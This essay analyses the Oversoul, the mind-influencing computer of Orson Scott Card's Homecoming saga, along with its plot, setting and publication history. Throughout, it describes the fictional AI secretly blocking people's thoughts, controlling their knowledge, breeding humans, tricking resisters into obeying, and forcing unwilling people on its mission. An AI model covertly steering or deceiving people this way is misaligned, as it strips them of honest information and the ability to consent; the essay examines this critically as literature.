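# The Oversoul in Orson Scott Card's Homecoming Saga

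## The planet Harmony and the computer its people worship

The Oversoul is the master computer of Harmony, the planet where the American writer Orson Scott Card set most of his Homecoming saga, a series of five science fiction novels. The people of Harmony worship it as a god or a goddess. For forty million years it has watched over them and kept them from developing the means to fight a large-scale war. It does this partly by interfering with their thoughts. When someone starts to think about a forbidden idea, the Oversoul distracts that person until they forget it. When the first novel opens, the people of Harmony do not know that it does this or that it is a computer.

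### Card and the five novels

Card, a lifelong Mormon born in 1951, worked as a missionary in Brazil before he began writing science fiction. He became known for *Ender's Game* (1985) and *Speaker for the Dead* (1986). Each won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the field's two main prizes, and according to SF Encyclopedia's *Card, Orson Scott*, he was the first author to win both in successive years. Homecoming was his fourth long series, and he modelled its plot on the opening of the Book of Mormon.

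Tor Books published the first novel, *The Memory of Earth*, in 1992, followed by *The Call of Earth* in 1993, *The Ships of Earth* in 1994, and *Earthfall* and then *Earthborn* in 1995. Some lists date *The Call of Earth* to 1992, but Kirkus Reviews' *The Call of Earth* gives its publication date as 1 January 1993, and Card's copyright notice has the same year. Three of the later titles changed before publication. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, a review in the journal *Dialogue* from when Tor still planned to publish the first volume in 1991, calls the second volume *The Promise of Earth*, the fourth *The Voyage to Earth* and the fifth *The People of Earth*.

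Long before the first novel, wars ruin Earth and the survivors flee into space. Some settle Harmony and build the Oversoul to keep their descendants from repeating the disaster. Forty million years later, the computer is breaking down. It chooses a family from the city of Basilica and guides them across the desert to Vusadka, the founders' landing place, where the old starships still stand. There the family makes one ship fit to fly, to return to Earth and seek help from the Keeper of Earth, the unseen intelligence on which the founders modelled the Oversoul. The first three novels follow the family from Basilica to the ships. In *Earthfall* they found a colony on Earth, where, according to Publishers Weekly, two other intelligent species have evolved while humans were away. *Earthborn* takes place hundreds of years later, when the colony has grown into cities and nations. The Oversoul has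 still not found the Keeper, according to the publisher Little, Brown.

### What the founders wanted to prevent

The refugees who named the planet Harmony had fled a nuclear war, and they believed that humanity would not survive another global one. According to the description of the first three novels in Goodreads' *Homecoming*, they wanted their descendants to know and use science but never develop the transport and advanced weapons with which they could destroy themselves. A master computer would enforce these limits. The founders altered human genes so that the computer could reach people's minds, and every later generation has inherited the change.

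The Oversoul was meant to limit the damage people could do, a narrower aim than abolishing violence. IGC Publishing's *The Memory of Earth Review* (2024) explains that it does not stop a murderer from murdering, but does keep biological weapons out of the murderer's reach. The same review says the founders hoped that humans would in time outgrow the instincts that had wrecked Earth, and vowed to stay away in the meantime.

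The colonists also left their descendants a way back. The fourth novel opens, in Macmillan's *Earthfall (Chapter 1)*, with the colonists enclosing their ships at Vusadka in a protective field and removing the oxygen inside so that nothing would corrode, in case their descendants someday wanted the ships. The Oversoul then kept all humans away from the large island where the ships stood. The colonists had made all of these arrangements, including the altered genes, and understood them. Their descendants still had the altered genes and the Oversoul, but at some point they forgot the reasons for both.

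Readers can easily get the date of Harmony's settlement wrong, because several published descriptions of the series do. The British publisher Hachette's page for *The Memory Of Earth* puts it "nearly forty years before" the story. The word "million" has evidently dropped out, since a longer blurb for the same novel at Open Library refers to "forty million years of social engineering". The figure is nearly 400 years on Goodreads' page for *The Memory of Earth*, fifty million at IGC Publishing, and 4,000 millennia, or four million years, on the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes.

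Card's own text confirms that the starships waited at Vusadka for forty million years. More than a million generations lived on Harmony in that time, at a little under forty years each, whereas human civilisation on Earth had lasted less than ten thousand years. Leaving out the word "million" changes the plot as well as the chronology, because in a colony forty years old some of the founders would still be alive, and anyone curious about the Oversoul could ask them.

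A second error is the statement in Macmillan's *The Complete Homecoming Saga*, the American publisher's page for the whole series, that "there are no wars" on Harmony. The blurb for the first novel makes the same claim. Card contradicts it within a few pages of the second novel's opening. In the chapter printed in Worlds Without End's *The Call of Earth*, a general nicknamed Moozh wakes from a bad dream, then kills the headmen of a dozen villages. The villagers at once swear devotion to his ruler, the Imperator. That evening a priest readily absolves the general, who has brought the Imperator much honour that day. Later in the book, Moozh captures Basilica.

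Harmony has wars, but small ones, fought by armies without the vehicles to carry them far or the weapons to destroy a civilisation. Moozh's campaign alone would not prove that earlier ages had wars, since the blurb for *The Call of Earth* credits him with using forbidden technology and he may be a symptom of the computer's decline. But Card writes the killing of the headmen as a normal day's work in an established empire, with routines for submission and forgiveness. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* also places Basilica between two rival and warlike nations. In the first novel, according to a reader's notes under the title *The Memory of Earth* on a University of Michigan website, a politician in Basilica wants the city to build war wagons for one neighbouring empire to use against another. The wagons are new and forbidden, but the hostility between the empires does not depend on them.

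### Basilica and the family at the centre

Basilica is a walled city governed by women. Men cannot own property inside its walls or visit its sacred lake. Marriages are one-year contracts that the partners can renew or let lapse, so many people in the city have half-brothers and stepsisters. Kirkus Reviews calls the city "matriarchal", but the reader at Michigan objects to the word because men have power there too. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* calls a social system based on female ownership of property "self-destructive". Early in *The Ships of Earth*, however, a woman who has just left the city realises that she has no habit of guarding against attack, because women had always been safe in Basilica.

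The family at the centre of the saga has one household outside the walls of Basilica and another inside. Volemak, the father, is a wealthy trader in exotic plants and one of the few men with a say in the city's politics. His title is the Wetchik, which reviewers often use as though it were his name. His wife, Rasa, runs the most prestigious school in Basilica from her own house and takes favoured students into the family as "nieces". The couple have renewed their marriage contract every year for fifteen years, which is so unusual in Basilica that other men take it as a challenge.

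Volemak has four sons when the story begins:

- Elemak, the eldest, is twenty-four. He leads trading caravans and is used to command. In the first chapter he comes home after 128 days on the road and mentions that he may have killed a robber with a pulse, a hand-held energy weapon meant for hunting.
- Mebbekew is a would-be actor who devotes most of his effort to seducing women.
- Issib has a severe physical disability. Near the city he gets about with the help of "floats", devices that hold him up in the air and move his limbs. Elsewhere he depends on a chair.
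- Nafai, the youngest and the main character of the first four books, is fourteen, nearly two metres tall and still at school. He talks too much. He also comes to hear the Oversoul more clearly than almost anyone.

Issib and Nafai are Rasa's children, and the two eldest, Elemak and Mebbekew, are their half-brothers. The two pairs are divided throughout the series, partly because the older pair do not revere the Oversoul and do not want to go to Earth.

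Four more members of the expedition matter to what follows. Luet, thirteen at the start, is the Waterseer of Basilica, a prophet whose dreams the city's women take as messages from the Oversoul. She later marries Nafai. Her elder sister Hushidh, who marries Issib, can see the loyalties between people as cords of light. Shedemei, a geneticist, prepared the store of seeds and embryos for the journey and resents having to leave her laboratory. Zdorab was librarian to Gaballufix, Volemak's chief rival in the city. Nafai brought him along after taking the Index, the device people use to question the Oversoul and search its memory. Sixteen people set out across the desert, and by Card's account only a few chose to go.

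### Known as a god, unknown as a machine

People on Harmony worship the Oversoul as part of daily life. In the saga's opening chapter, which Worlds Without End's *The Memory of Earth* reproduces, Nafai wakes before dawn in his father's house, kneels beside his mat, slaps his bare thighs and chest, offers the pain to the Oversoul, and puts his bed away. Card gives the prayer less space than the cold shower that follows. In the city, the religion belongs more to the women, who think of the Oversoul as female and commune with it most directly. When Nafai trespasses at their holy lake, some of them are ready to put him to death, but Luet stops them.

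Everyone on Harmony has heard of the Oversoul, most people pray to it, and some believe that they have received its words or its dreams. But people do not know that it is a machine built by human beings, or that it reaches into the minds of those who have never asked it for anything. IGC Publishing stresses that the Oversoul affects everyone's thinking without their being aware of it.

A woman in Basilica who dreams of the Oversoul knows she has had a dream, and she can tell it to a seer, act on it or ignore it. When the Oversoul instead blocks a thought, its influence is hidden, and as far as she can tell her mind has wandered. Her prayers show that she honours a god, and perhaps that she would obey it. Nobody has ever asked her whether a computer may choose which ideas she finishes, so her prayers can't show that she agrees to it. Elemak can refuse to pray, but the Oversoul can still block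 his thoughts because he carries the founders' genetic change, as his devout father does.

Learning that the Oversoul is a computer changes how the characters talk to it, though less than one might expect. On the road from Basilica, in *The Ships of Earth*, Rasa is at ease with its power over minds. She tells Shedemei that if robbers think of coming near, the Oversoul will make them forget. Luet is less comfortable. By *Earthfall* she tells the Oversoul that it is a computer program and marvels that she ever took it for a god. In the same chapter, her sister Hushidh begins to suspect that it is an enemy and demands to know what it is doing to the two of them, but she still addresses it as "Holy One".

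## How the Oversoul suppresses technology, and why it is failing

Many satellites watch Harmony from orbit, and the Oversoul records everything that happens there. Card puts the computer itself on the ground, although Hachette, like other publishers, places it "high in orbit", perhaps because of the satellites. In the opening chapter of *Earthfall*, available on Macmillan's site, Luet is living beside the starships at Vusadka, "where the Oversoul actually lived". She hears its voice far more easily there than she did in Basilica, so distance seems to affect how well the signal gets through.

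The founders' genetic changes let everyone on Harmony receive the Oversoul's signals, though most people receive them poorly. Even poor reception is enough for the Oversoul to distract someone. Only a few people, such as Nafai and Luet, hear it as a voice. The same sensitivity lets Hushidh see the ties between people, though she tells Nafai that she can't read minds.

The Oversoul can read thoughts, or at least Luet's. During an argument with it one night, she explains that she speaks aloud only because it makes her own thoughts clearer. When her daughter overhears, Luet continues the argument silently, and the Oversoul still follows it. The Oversoul would almost certainly need this ability to block thoughts.

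### Losing a thought

When the Oversoul distracts someone to block a thought, it must feel much like ordinary daydreaming. Card gives a good example of daydreaming when Luet lies awake before the voyage to Earth, worrying about spending it frozen in a machine. That reminds her of a fairy tale about a girl who sleeps for years, and she starts to find fault with the ending. Then she wonders why her mind has wandered so far, remembers the voyage, and goes back to worrying. Nothing in the scene suggests that the Oversoul caused this. Unlike Luet, a person whom the Oversoul has blocked doesn't notice that their mind has wandered or return to the original thought.

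IGC Publishing gives wagons for carrying war equipment as a typical forbidden idea. Suppose a quartermaster in one of Harmony's armies has more grain than his animals can carry. He sees a log roll down a bank and begins to wonder whether a platform on rollers could take the load. The Oversoul detects where the thought is going and turns his attention to a lame camel or his supper. He forgets the idea, and nobody builds a wagon. The army sets out at walking pace with only what its men and animals can carry on their backs, and it has to stop or turn back when food runs low. It may sack the next city, but it can't take a large force and heavy equipment across a continent.

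Blocking removes the idea but not the problem that prompted it. The quartermaster still has too much grain, so he may think of the wagon again next week, and so may anyone else with a heavy load. The Oversoul has to catch the idea every time, because once somebody builds a wagon, other people can see it and copy it. Nafai and Issib are among the few who ever notice the Oversoul blocking their thoughts.

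Besides suppressing inventions, the Oversoul used blocking to keep people away from the starships. Rasa's claim that blocking also protects the caravan from robbers has less support. She makes it in the opening chapter of *The Ships of Earth*, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, as a believer trying to reassure a nervous companion. Elemak, who has led caravans for years, wants everyone to keep quiet because a woman's voice can carry for miles on the breeze. Shedemei sides with him, pointing out that the Oversoul has not always kept them out of danger.

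### What people may know and build

The Oversoul also controls what people can look up. According to the blurb for the first novel, it has carried out its mission "by control of the data banks" as well as by interfering with thoughts. It needs both methods because people could otherwise find a suppressed idea in a library or work it out themselves.

The pulse, Elemak's hunting weapon, shows the effect of the Oversoul's control of knowledge. People on Harmony can make pulses and recharge them in sunlight, but they do not know how to repair them. When a battery wears out, the owner throws the weapon away.

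The technology that results is an odd mixture:

| | What people have | What they do not have |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Camels and other animals; floats that move a disabled man's limbs, but only near Basilica and the starships | Wagons, cars and aircraft |
| Communication | Computers that link up with the city once they are close to it | Instant communication over long distances |
| Weapons | Bows; pulses that recharge in sunlight | Biological weapons and other means of killing on a large scale |
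| Other knowledge | Genetics, the storage of living embryos, holographic disguises | Space travel |

Publishers Weekly describes the colonists as living at "a relatively low technological level", which is true of their caravans but not their laboratories. The founders' rule depends on how far away a device lets people do harm, and to how many at once, much more than on how advanced it is. The Oversoul forbids wagons, which are simple, but people in Basilica own costumes that project a false image of the wearer, which no wheelwright could make. A pulse at its highest setting can blow a man to pieces at point-blank range, but its range is only about a quarter that of a good bow made by the Gorayni, one of the warlike peoples near Basilica, so it can be used for murder but is of little use in war.

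The same reasoning explains the ban on instant long-distance communication. An emperor whose orders travel by camel can't direct several distant armies at once, and he will struggle to hold a large empire together. Short-range links wouldn't help him do either, so the Oversoul can allow them. Shedemei's computer, for example, can connect with Basilica and guide her home once she is close to the city.

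Genetics is a harder case, because the knowledge that lets Shedemei store embryos for a new world is close to the knowledge needed for a biological weapon. The Oversoul keeps such weapons from people, yet it lets her have a laboratory and a brilliant career. It must therefore block only particular lines of thought within a science. According to the series description on the website Margins, the founders wanted it to stop "potentially dangerous ideas". Almost any idea in genetics could be dangerous, so the Oversoul has to judge each one.

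### Dreams and visions

Blocking can only stop people from doing things, so when the Oversoul wants somebody to act, it sends a dream or a vision, or speaks to one of the few who can hear it. In the jacket copy at Open Library, the plot starts with a vision of destruction that the Oversoul sends to Volemak on the road to Basilica.

Smith's *Sacred Sci-Fi*, an essay on Card's fiction as a modern Mormon mythology, draws on a passage early in *The Memory of Earth* to explain how such messages work. The Oversoul sends raw information directly to the mind, and the receiver's brain turns it into words and images. Two people could therefore receive the same message and describe it quite differently.

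Shedemei's dream is a good example. The Oversoul needed someone to take seeds and embryos to Earth and bring them to life there. She dreamed that she floated through the air scattering seeds, and that as they grew the desert turned into forest and meadow, full of animals. If Smith's account applies to her, the task came from the Oversoul, and her own mind may well have added the floating. The dream also left out much of what the task would involve. When Rasa reminds her of it, Shedemei is three days into a desert crossing, sick from the motion of her camel and about to marry a man she has never met. She looks around at a few thorny plants and says that this is not her dream.

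The Oversoul's dreams do not force anyone to obey them. Shedemei almost turns back several times, and as far as she can tell, the Oversoul does nothing to stop her. She stays because she is responsible for the cargo. Nobody else in the caravan would know how to revive the species in it, or which ones have to go first so that the later ones have something to live on.

Smith also cites a later passage, in *Earthfall*, on how hard it can be to tell thoughts sent by the Oversoul from one's own. A waking impulse is harder to check than a dream, which has a beginning and an end and which the dreamer can discuss with other people. Someone who suddenly feels that she should leave the city may have received an instruction, or she may simply want to go.

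### Breeding better listeners

Some people hear the Oversoul better than others, and children can inherit the ability. When the Oversoul realised that it might break down completely before it finished its work, it began influencing people to have children together so that each generation would hear it more clearly than the last. Kirkus Reviews describes the aim as "humans capable of direct communication". TV Tropes links the breeding programme to the sixteen people who leave for Earth, a journey the Oversoul had been preparing for.

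The Oversoul wanted people who could receive its signal better. It only has to disturb a man's concentration to make him forget about wagons, but to get a starship repaired, it must give detailed instructions, and the people doing the work must be able to ask questions and understand the answers. Better receivers also help because its signal is getting weaker.

Breeding people for a trait takes generations, so the Oversoul must have seen trouble coming well before Volemak had his vision, and probably before he was born. The blurb for the first novel says that "now there is a problem", which makes it sound as though the Oversoul had only just discovered its faults.

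The people it bred knew nothing about this. Luet and Hushidh, two of the most gifted, grew up in Rasa's school without knowing who their parents were. On the road from Basilica, Shedemei comes close to guessing that somebody has been matching couples, but she suspects Rasa. She asks Rasa whether she would have been there if Nafai had not happened to bring the librarian Zdorab out of the city, and accuses her of counting the expedition's eight men and eight women to make sure the numbers matched. Rasa replies that the Oversoul chose Shedemei. Shedemei, a geneticist, then complains that nobody in the caravan except Rasa has proved able to have children.

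By the time the travellers are preparing the starship, Hushidh understands that the Oversoul chose them for their sensitivity to it and "bent and manipulated all their lives" to bring them to Vusadka. She is often glad that it paid them so much attention, but at other times she resents it for not leaving them to work out their own lives.

### The breakdown

The founders designed the Oversoul to last twenty million years, but it has been running for twice that long when the first novel opens. According to the novel's blurb, it can no longer access parts of its memory, and its power supply is becoming unreliable. As a result, it is losing its ability to communicate with people and control them.

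Ambitious people on Harmony can now hold on to ideas that the Oversoul would once have made them forget. A politician in Basilica can think about war wagons long enough to propose building them, and he can persuade others because they no longer forget the idea either. The same blurb describes the effect as men "beginning to think about power, wealth, and conquest", which can't be quite right, since Harmony already has warlike empires.

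The damage soon shows in Basilica, which by the start of the third novel has fallen to Moozh, who resists the Oversoul and uses its guidance for his own ends. Rasa says the Oversoul has made clear that the city will be destroyed, along with anyone who stays.

The Oversoul's larger forecast is that, unless someone repairs it, a catastrophic war will break out within a thousand years. That is more than twenty-five generations, at a little under forty years each, and none of the people it recruits will live to see whether the forecast was right. A thousand years is short, however, compared with the forty million years the Oversoul has already served.

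The forecast concerns Harmony, but the travellers are going to settle on Earth. They are giving up their homes mainly for the people they leave behind and those people's distant descendants, so it isn't surprising that some of them would rather turn back. Elemak tells Rasa that half the caravan would return to the city at once if they could, and that he may be one of them.

### Why the Oversoul looks to Earth

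The founders modelled the Oversoul on the Keeper of Earth, so the Keeper is the obvious source of advice on repairing it. The publisher Orbit calls Earth, a thousand light-years away, the "only hope of repair".

Accounts differ on who would repair the Oversoul. According to Open Library, the Oversoul has to send its core to Earth, where it will connect with the master computer for repair and reprogramming. In Kirkus's review of the first novel, the Oversoul reasons that a new civilisation must have arisen on Earth by now. The Oversoul can't be certain that either plan's assumptions hold. The first assumes that a machine older than the Oversoul is still working after forty million years, when the Oversoul itself is worn out. The second assumes that a ruined planet has recovered and produced people, or something like people, who understand computers.

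The Oversoul does have one kind of evidence that something on Earth is still active. The family have been dreaming of malevolent, intelligent giant rats and of ugly, batlike creatures that seem friendly. These dreams come from the Keeper and travel faster than light. According to Kirkus, the Oversoul gathers the family at Vusadka after prompting from Earth. Yet it does not know what the dreams mean or why the Keeper sent them. Much like the women of Basilica, who receive messages from an intelligence they can't see, it has to guess at the sender's purposes. It is still searching for the Keeper centuries later, in *Earthborn*.

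The rescue also requires the Oversoul to break its most important rule. After preventing people from building wagons for forty million years, it must now teach some of them to fly a starship. This is dangerous because, according to the jacket copy at Open Library, even a computer that people worship as a god can't guarantee that they will use knowledge only as it intends.

The Oversoul also needs people who will do physical work for it, because it can put an idea into someone's head but cannot move ship parts itself. In the first chapter of *Earthfall*, adults and children hurry between the old ships, removing the parts that still function so that they can make one ship fit to fly. According to Kirkus, there are six ships, all only partly working.

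### What the Oversoul cannot see

The founders restricted the Oversoul as well as the people. The plan to have it reprogrammed on Earth suggests that it can't rewrite its own rules. *The Ships of Earth* shows that its programming also contains loops, which return a search to where it started, and blocks, which stop a search. These can hide things from the Oversoul itself.

The travellers can work on this problem because they have the Index, which *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* describes as a brass ball that gives access to all the Oversoul's memories of Earth. With the Index, they can ask a question, and ask another if the answer is unsatisfactory, instead of waiting for the Oversoul to send a dream that they then have to interpret.

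Issib becomes one of the best at using the Index, and Zdorab is even better. Before Shedemei meets Zdorab, she thinks he is a dull coward who let a boy talk him out of the one precious thing in his care. But he was an archivist, and he uses those skills to find an indirect route to information when the direct one loops or is blocked.

It is hard to notice a block in your own mind. The quartermaster doesn't search for his lost idea because he doesn't know he has lost one, and the Oversoul has the same problem when its program steers it away from part of its own memory. Zdorab can help because he is outside the program. He can notice that a line of questions keeps returning to the same place, become suspicious, and try a different line. The Oversoul therefore needs people to explore its memory as well as to repair the ships.

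The largest of these hidden things is Vusadka, the ancient starport. After years of travelling, the family settle in a village called Dostatok and live there for eight years before Nafai finds the starport and opens it. The protective field comes down, breathable air returns to the landing place, and Nafai receives the cloak of the starmaster, which joins him more closely to the Oversoul. The Oversoul is also at Vusadka, so in keeping people away from the ships it had kept them away from itself. When the travellers arrive, it learns more about itself.

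## Nafai and Issib discover that their thoughts are blocked

In *The Memory of Earth*, Issib realises while studying in Basilica that the Oversoul keeps certain ideas out of people's thoughts, including his and his brother Nafai's. The brothers try to hold on to the blocked ideas, and in doing so they learn what the Oversoul really is and that it is in danger. Nafai begins to hear its voice, and the Oversoul starts working with the brothers instead of against them.

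### Noticing a missing thought

A lost thought is easier to notice while studying. A man who loses an idea while loading a camel has no record of it, but a reader still has the page in front of him. If he reads a passage three times and still can't say what it is about, he has some reason to suspect that something is blocking him, especially if he understood the passages around it. Even so, Issib's task is harder than Zdorab's later work with the Oversoul's memory, because the gap Issib has to find is in his own mind.

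Having a brother also helps each of them notice the blocking. The Oversoul can distract both of them, but unless it does so at the same moment, one will see the other lose his train of thought.

Card gives no hint in the opening chapter, available at Worlds Without End, that thoughts are being blocked, but Nafai is already bothered by people who seem to know what he is thinking. He has overheard his mother's friend Dhelembuvex say that he thinks about women, and he wonders how she could tell from one look at him before deciding that she knows what boys of fourteen are like. Later that morning it annoys him that Elemak always seems to know what he is thinking, though Elemak can see that he is wet, naked and cold. Neither of them can read his mind. Nafai doesn't wonder whether the Oversoul, which he has just prayed to, can do so, though it very probably can.

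The chapter also shows how stubborn Nafai is. He is freezing after his shower but refuses to run to his room, because running would mean admitting that the cold bothers him. He has also just decided to sleep on the floor. This is mostly vanity, but he will need the same stubbornness against the Oversoul.

### Holding on to a forbidden idea

According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul can make people who pursue a forbidden idea suddenly stupid or forgetful until they move on to something else, and overcoming this takes a lot of willpower. Someone who forgets the idea has nothing left to wonder about, but someone who becomes stupid may still know what he was trying to think about and find that he can't do it. If he was thinking clearly a minute earlier, he will want to know what happened.

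Making people forget is therefore the better method for the Oversoul, but it works best on people with no special interest in the idea. Nafai and Issib keep returning to it, and each time the Oversoul stops them, they have another chance to notice that their thoughts are being blocked.

The most prominent forbidden idea in the first novel is the wagon, and according to TV Tropes the ban extends to the wheel. Anyone who manages to keep the idea of a cart in his head must wonder why such clever people never thought of it before, particularly in a household where Issib floats through the air.

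How much the brothers' resistance strains the Oversoul depends on how blocking works. Kirkus says that the Oversoul implanted the blocks in Harmony's people ages ago and that they are now breaking down. If so, the Oversoul would spend no effort when two boys struggle against them. In *Levi reviewed The memory of earth by Orson Scott Card*, a reader's review on the website BookWyrm, Levi says that the Oversoul gets its computing power from satellites, which have been falling out of the sky for millions of years. If it uses that power to block thoughts as they arise, its attention is limited and shrinking. It could deflect a casual thought about wagons with one nudge, but it would have to watch two brothers who return to the idea on purpose for as long as they keep it up, and neglect something else in the meantime.

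The second picture fits the rest of the story better. The Oversoul follows what people are thinking and can respond to it, and the effect that TV Tropes describes ends when the person changes the subject. A block implanted long ago would also have trouble stopping an idea nobody had yet had. So the brothers' experiment probably took up some of the Oversoul's attention, and at a bad time. Gaballufix was trying to ally Basilica with Potokgavan, a neighbouring power, against the Gorayni, and to draw the city into a war that the Oversoul's blocks should have prevented. His soldiers were already in the streets, disguised by holograms. If the experiment left the Oversoul with less attention for Gaballufix, the brothers had made his politics slightly easier, though they had no way of knowing it.

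### From defiance to cooperation

Accounts of the novel disagree about whom the Oversoul approaches first. Kirkus names Nafai, but the jacket copy at Open Library begins with the Oversoul sending a vision to his father, Volemak, and then describes the sons being drawn in soon afterwards. TV Tropes introduces Nafai as a boy who hears voices he thinks come from the Oversoul, and who discovers what it is with Issib's help.

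The order of events affects how we understand Nafai's defiance. If his father's vision comes first, Nafai has a question to answer before he has anything to rebel against. Michael R. Collings, the professor of English who wrote *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, tells the story in this order in his review. The Oversoul sends Volemak dreams and visions because it knows that its powers are failing. The two eldest sons rebel, while Nafai tries to understand what his father has seen. Nafai is therefore less rebellious than he looks, because he resists the Oversoul largely to find out what it is and stops once he knows.

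Collings calls Issib "passively loyal", an odd description of the person whose studies led to the discovery. He may mean only that Issib stays loyal to his father when Elemak and Mebbekew do not, which wouldn't stop Issib from taking an interest in how his father's god influences people's thoughts. Collings also calls Issib as capable as Nafai, which fits the discovery much better.

Learning that the Oversoul is in trouble seems to persuade Nafai. While he thinks of it as a god, he can obey or disobey it but hardly help it. A machine that is wearing out does need help, and Nafai can see for himself what happens in Basilica as the Oversoul fails. Discovering that it had been interfering with his thoughts might have turned him against it for good, but he learns the reason at nearly the same time, and it is a serious one. He can resent what the Oversoul did to him and still not want Harmony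 to destroy itself.

The Oversoul also changes its approach. It could have kept blocking the brothers' thoughts, but they already knew what it was doing. By talking to Nafai, it gains a helper and no longer has to struggle with him. Kirkus says that the Oversoul hopes to persuade Nafai and others in his family to secure the Index, which will let it talk directly with everyone. At first, the task is limited to going back into the city for the Index, which the brothers initially try to buy.

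This is much closer to consent than anything the women of Basilica give when they pray. Nafai knows that the Oversoul is a computer that interferes with thoughts, and he knows why it wants his help. He has also shown that he can resist it. But he doesn't know about its breeding programme, and he can't know that the errand to fetch the Index will end with the Oversoul telling him to kill a man.

If the Oversoul's breeding programme influenced who Nafai's ancestors were, then the Oversoul helped to make the boy who now agrees with it. His agreement may still be real, since everybody's character comes from somewhere, and a child of musical parents can still choose to play the violin. But parents do not usually arrange several generations of marriages to produce a child for a particular purpose, as the Oversoul may have done.

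Nafai does seem able to refuse the Oversoul later. When it offers him the cloak of the starmaster, it has Shedemei in mind as its second choice in case he turns it down. The Oversoul would not need a second choice if it could make him accept.

### Volemak and Luet

Volemak accepts without investigating that the Oversoul sent his vision, because he already believes in the Oversoul, which according to TV Tropes is unusual for a man in Basilica. His obedience soon leads him to do things that look like terrible decisions to anyone who hasn't had the vision, and his steward, Rashgallivak, takes control of the family fortune, at first to protect it. The Oversoul warns Volemak in another vision to leave the city, and he takes his sons into the desert.

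The warning turns out to be correct. Gaballufix has been plotting to have Volemak and Roptat, another of the city's most powerful men, killed and to frame Nafai for the crime. Volemak might have been killed if he had waited to find out what was sending him visions.

The accurate warning shows Volemak only that its sender is well informed, not what the sender is or what it will want next. The Oversoul next wants his four sons to go back to Basilica and get the Index from Gaballufix, the man who wanted Volemak dead, and Volemak sends them. While the family is camped in the desert, he also recites a poem naming the river after Elemak and the valley after Mebbekew, the two sons least inclined to believe him.

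Volemak's faith in the Oversoul has limits, though some summaries of the saga call it unshakeable. Smith describes an episode in *The Ships of Earth* in which the travellers have trouble finding food and Volemak's faith falters. This weakens his authority, since he leads the family because the Oversoul speaks to him. Nafai could take charge, but he lets his father choose where to hunt, which restores Volemak's position and keeps the peace among the brothers. Nafai has known for years that the Oversoul is a failing machine, so he learns less than his father does from another sign that it can't provide for everything.

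Luet has served the Oversoul since before the story begins, and her connection to it is the strongest known, according to TV Tropes. Smith notes that nearly all the saga's seers are women, so Luet, unlike Volemak, also belongs to an established tradition. When she says that a dream comes from the Oversoul, people in the city know how to respond.

Levi reads the novel as a story about hearing from God and lists several questions it explores, including how to hear correctly and "get myself out of the way", and how to listen without losing one's own agency. The first is a question for a seer like Luet, who has to separate the message from whatever her own mind has added. She can get better at that with practice, since some of her interpretations will turn out right and others wrong. But even great skill at interpreting dreams would not keep her from being mistaken about who is sending them,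 and she later tells the Oversoul that she was.

Nafai faces the question about agency before he has had much practice listening. He encounters the Oversoul as an obstacle in his own mind, and by pushing against it he learns something Luet had not learned in years of service. Resisting the Oversoul can show him that it is there and how strong it is, but when it begins to explain itself, he has to take much of the explanation on trust, as Luet and his father do.

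### Why a computer that can steer minds asks for help

The simplest explanation is that the Oversoul has become too weak to force anyone. The brothers' success supports this, because if two students can resist the Oversoul, it can't rely on controlling a whole expedition.

But the Oversoul's weakness does more to explain why it needs people now than why it deals honestly with any of them. Even a weak Oversoul can use people without asking them. TV Tropes describes a trick that it uses on those most able to resist it. It sends them a vision of the action it wants, forbids them to carry it out, and counts on them to disobey. Someone who falls for this does what the Oversoul wants while believing that he has defied it. Nafai, who had already been defying it, would have been an obvious target. The Oversoul also uses people on its own side. The same page says that it encouraged some of the main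 characters' worst blunders because they served its plan.

A better explanation is that the Oversoul needs people who will pursue a hard question when nobody has given them the answer, as Issib and Nafai have proved they will. According to the jacket copy at Open Library, someone on Harmony must be "given back the knowledge of space travel", and a person can't repair a starship while the Oversoul is making him forget about wagons. But the Oversoul doesn't strictly need people who can break through its blocks, since it could stop blocking anyone it liked.

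An episode with bows and arrows shows why the Oversoul can't just put the necessary knowledge into the head of someone it controls. According to TV Tropes, the travellers have to learn to make and use bows, so they ask the Oversoul for help. Its stored knowledge would help them no more than reading about archery, and they would still have to practise. It gives them muscle memory instead, which works because shooting is largely reflex. But reflexes would not help someone decide which parts of six half-broken starships are worth saving, or notice a gap in the Oversoul's own memory.

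People who understand a starship can also use it for their own purposes, so the Oversoul has to care about their characters. TV Tropes says that Nafai was only its fourth choice for starmaster, the commander of the ship. Elemak would have been the first, but the Oversoul couldn't trust him not to take over the expedition. It thought Mebbekew too stupid, and Issib was not physically up to the job. If the Oversoul could have controlled its starmaster, it could have chosen Elemak despite his ambition and had a leader with years of experience. Instead, it chose Nafai, who was less experienced but whom it could trust.

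This explains why the Oversoul wanted willing people in a few positions, but it does not mean the Oversoul wanted everyone to be willing. In the opening of *The Ships of Earth*, excerpted at Barnes & Noble, Rasa says that she, Nafai, Luet and Hushidh came willingly, more or less. Shedemei says that she never asked for her dream. The publisher's description mentions the resentment of those "who were forced to join". The Oversoul needed Shedemei's skill with seeds and embryos as much as it needed Nafai, and it took her even though she was unwilling.

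Perhaps, instead, the Oversoul's program allows it to prevent harm but not to direct people's lives. IGC Publishing reports that the Oversoul says roughly this about itself. It claims not to impinge on free will when it limits the damage people can do, for example by keeping a murderer from flying to another city to avoid capture. If so, it is allowed to keep Nafai from inventing an aeroplane but has to ask him before it sends him to fetch the Index.

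This rule is clear, and it may describe the lives of most people on Harmony fairly well, but it doesn't describe the lives of the people in the caravan. The Oversoul influenced who their parents were and brought them together for the journey. TV Tropes lists the destruction of Basilica as its fallback plan, which would scatter the people most receptive to the Oversoul and spread their genes across Harmony in case the voyage to Earth failed. A program that forbade the Oversoul to direct lives would surely have forbidden this plan.

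The rule may have an exception, in which case it doesn't explain why the Oversoul asked Nafai instead of directing him. According to the jacket copy, the Oversoul "must interfere directly with individuals" to save the planet, which suggests that it did not normally do so. Its program may let it direct a few lives, including Nafai's, to prevent a war that would end all of them. The claim about free will also comes from the Oversoul itself, which has good reason to describe its own interference as modest.

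Smith thinks the Oversoul limits its interventions so that it never interferes with human freedom or moral responsibility, because Card's religion requires people to choose their own destiny. This fits the way Card wrote the story. Four sons hear about their father's visions and respond differently, and Collings thinks Card mainly wants to get their motives right, such as loyalty, ambition and fear. If the Oversoul had made Elemak ambitious and Nafai loyal by adjusting their thoughts, neither brother would deserve blame or credit, and the story would no longer be about their own motives.

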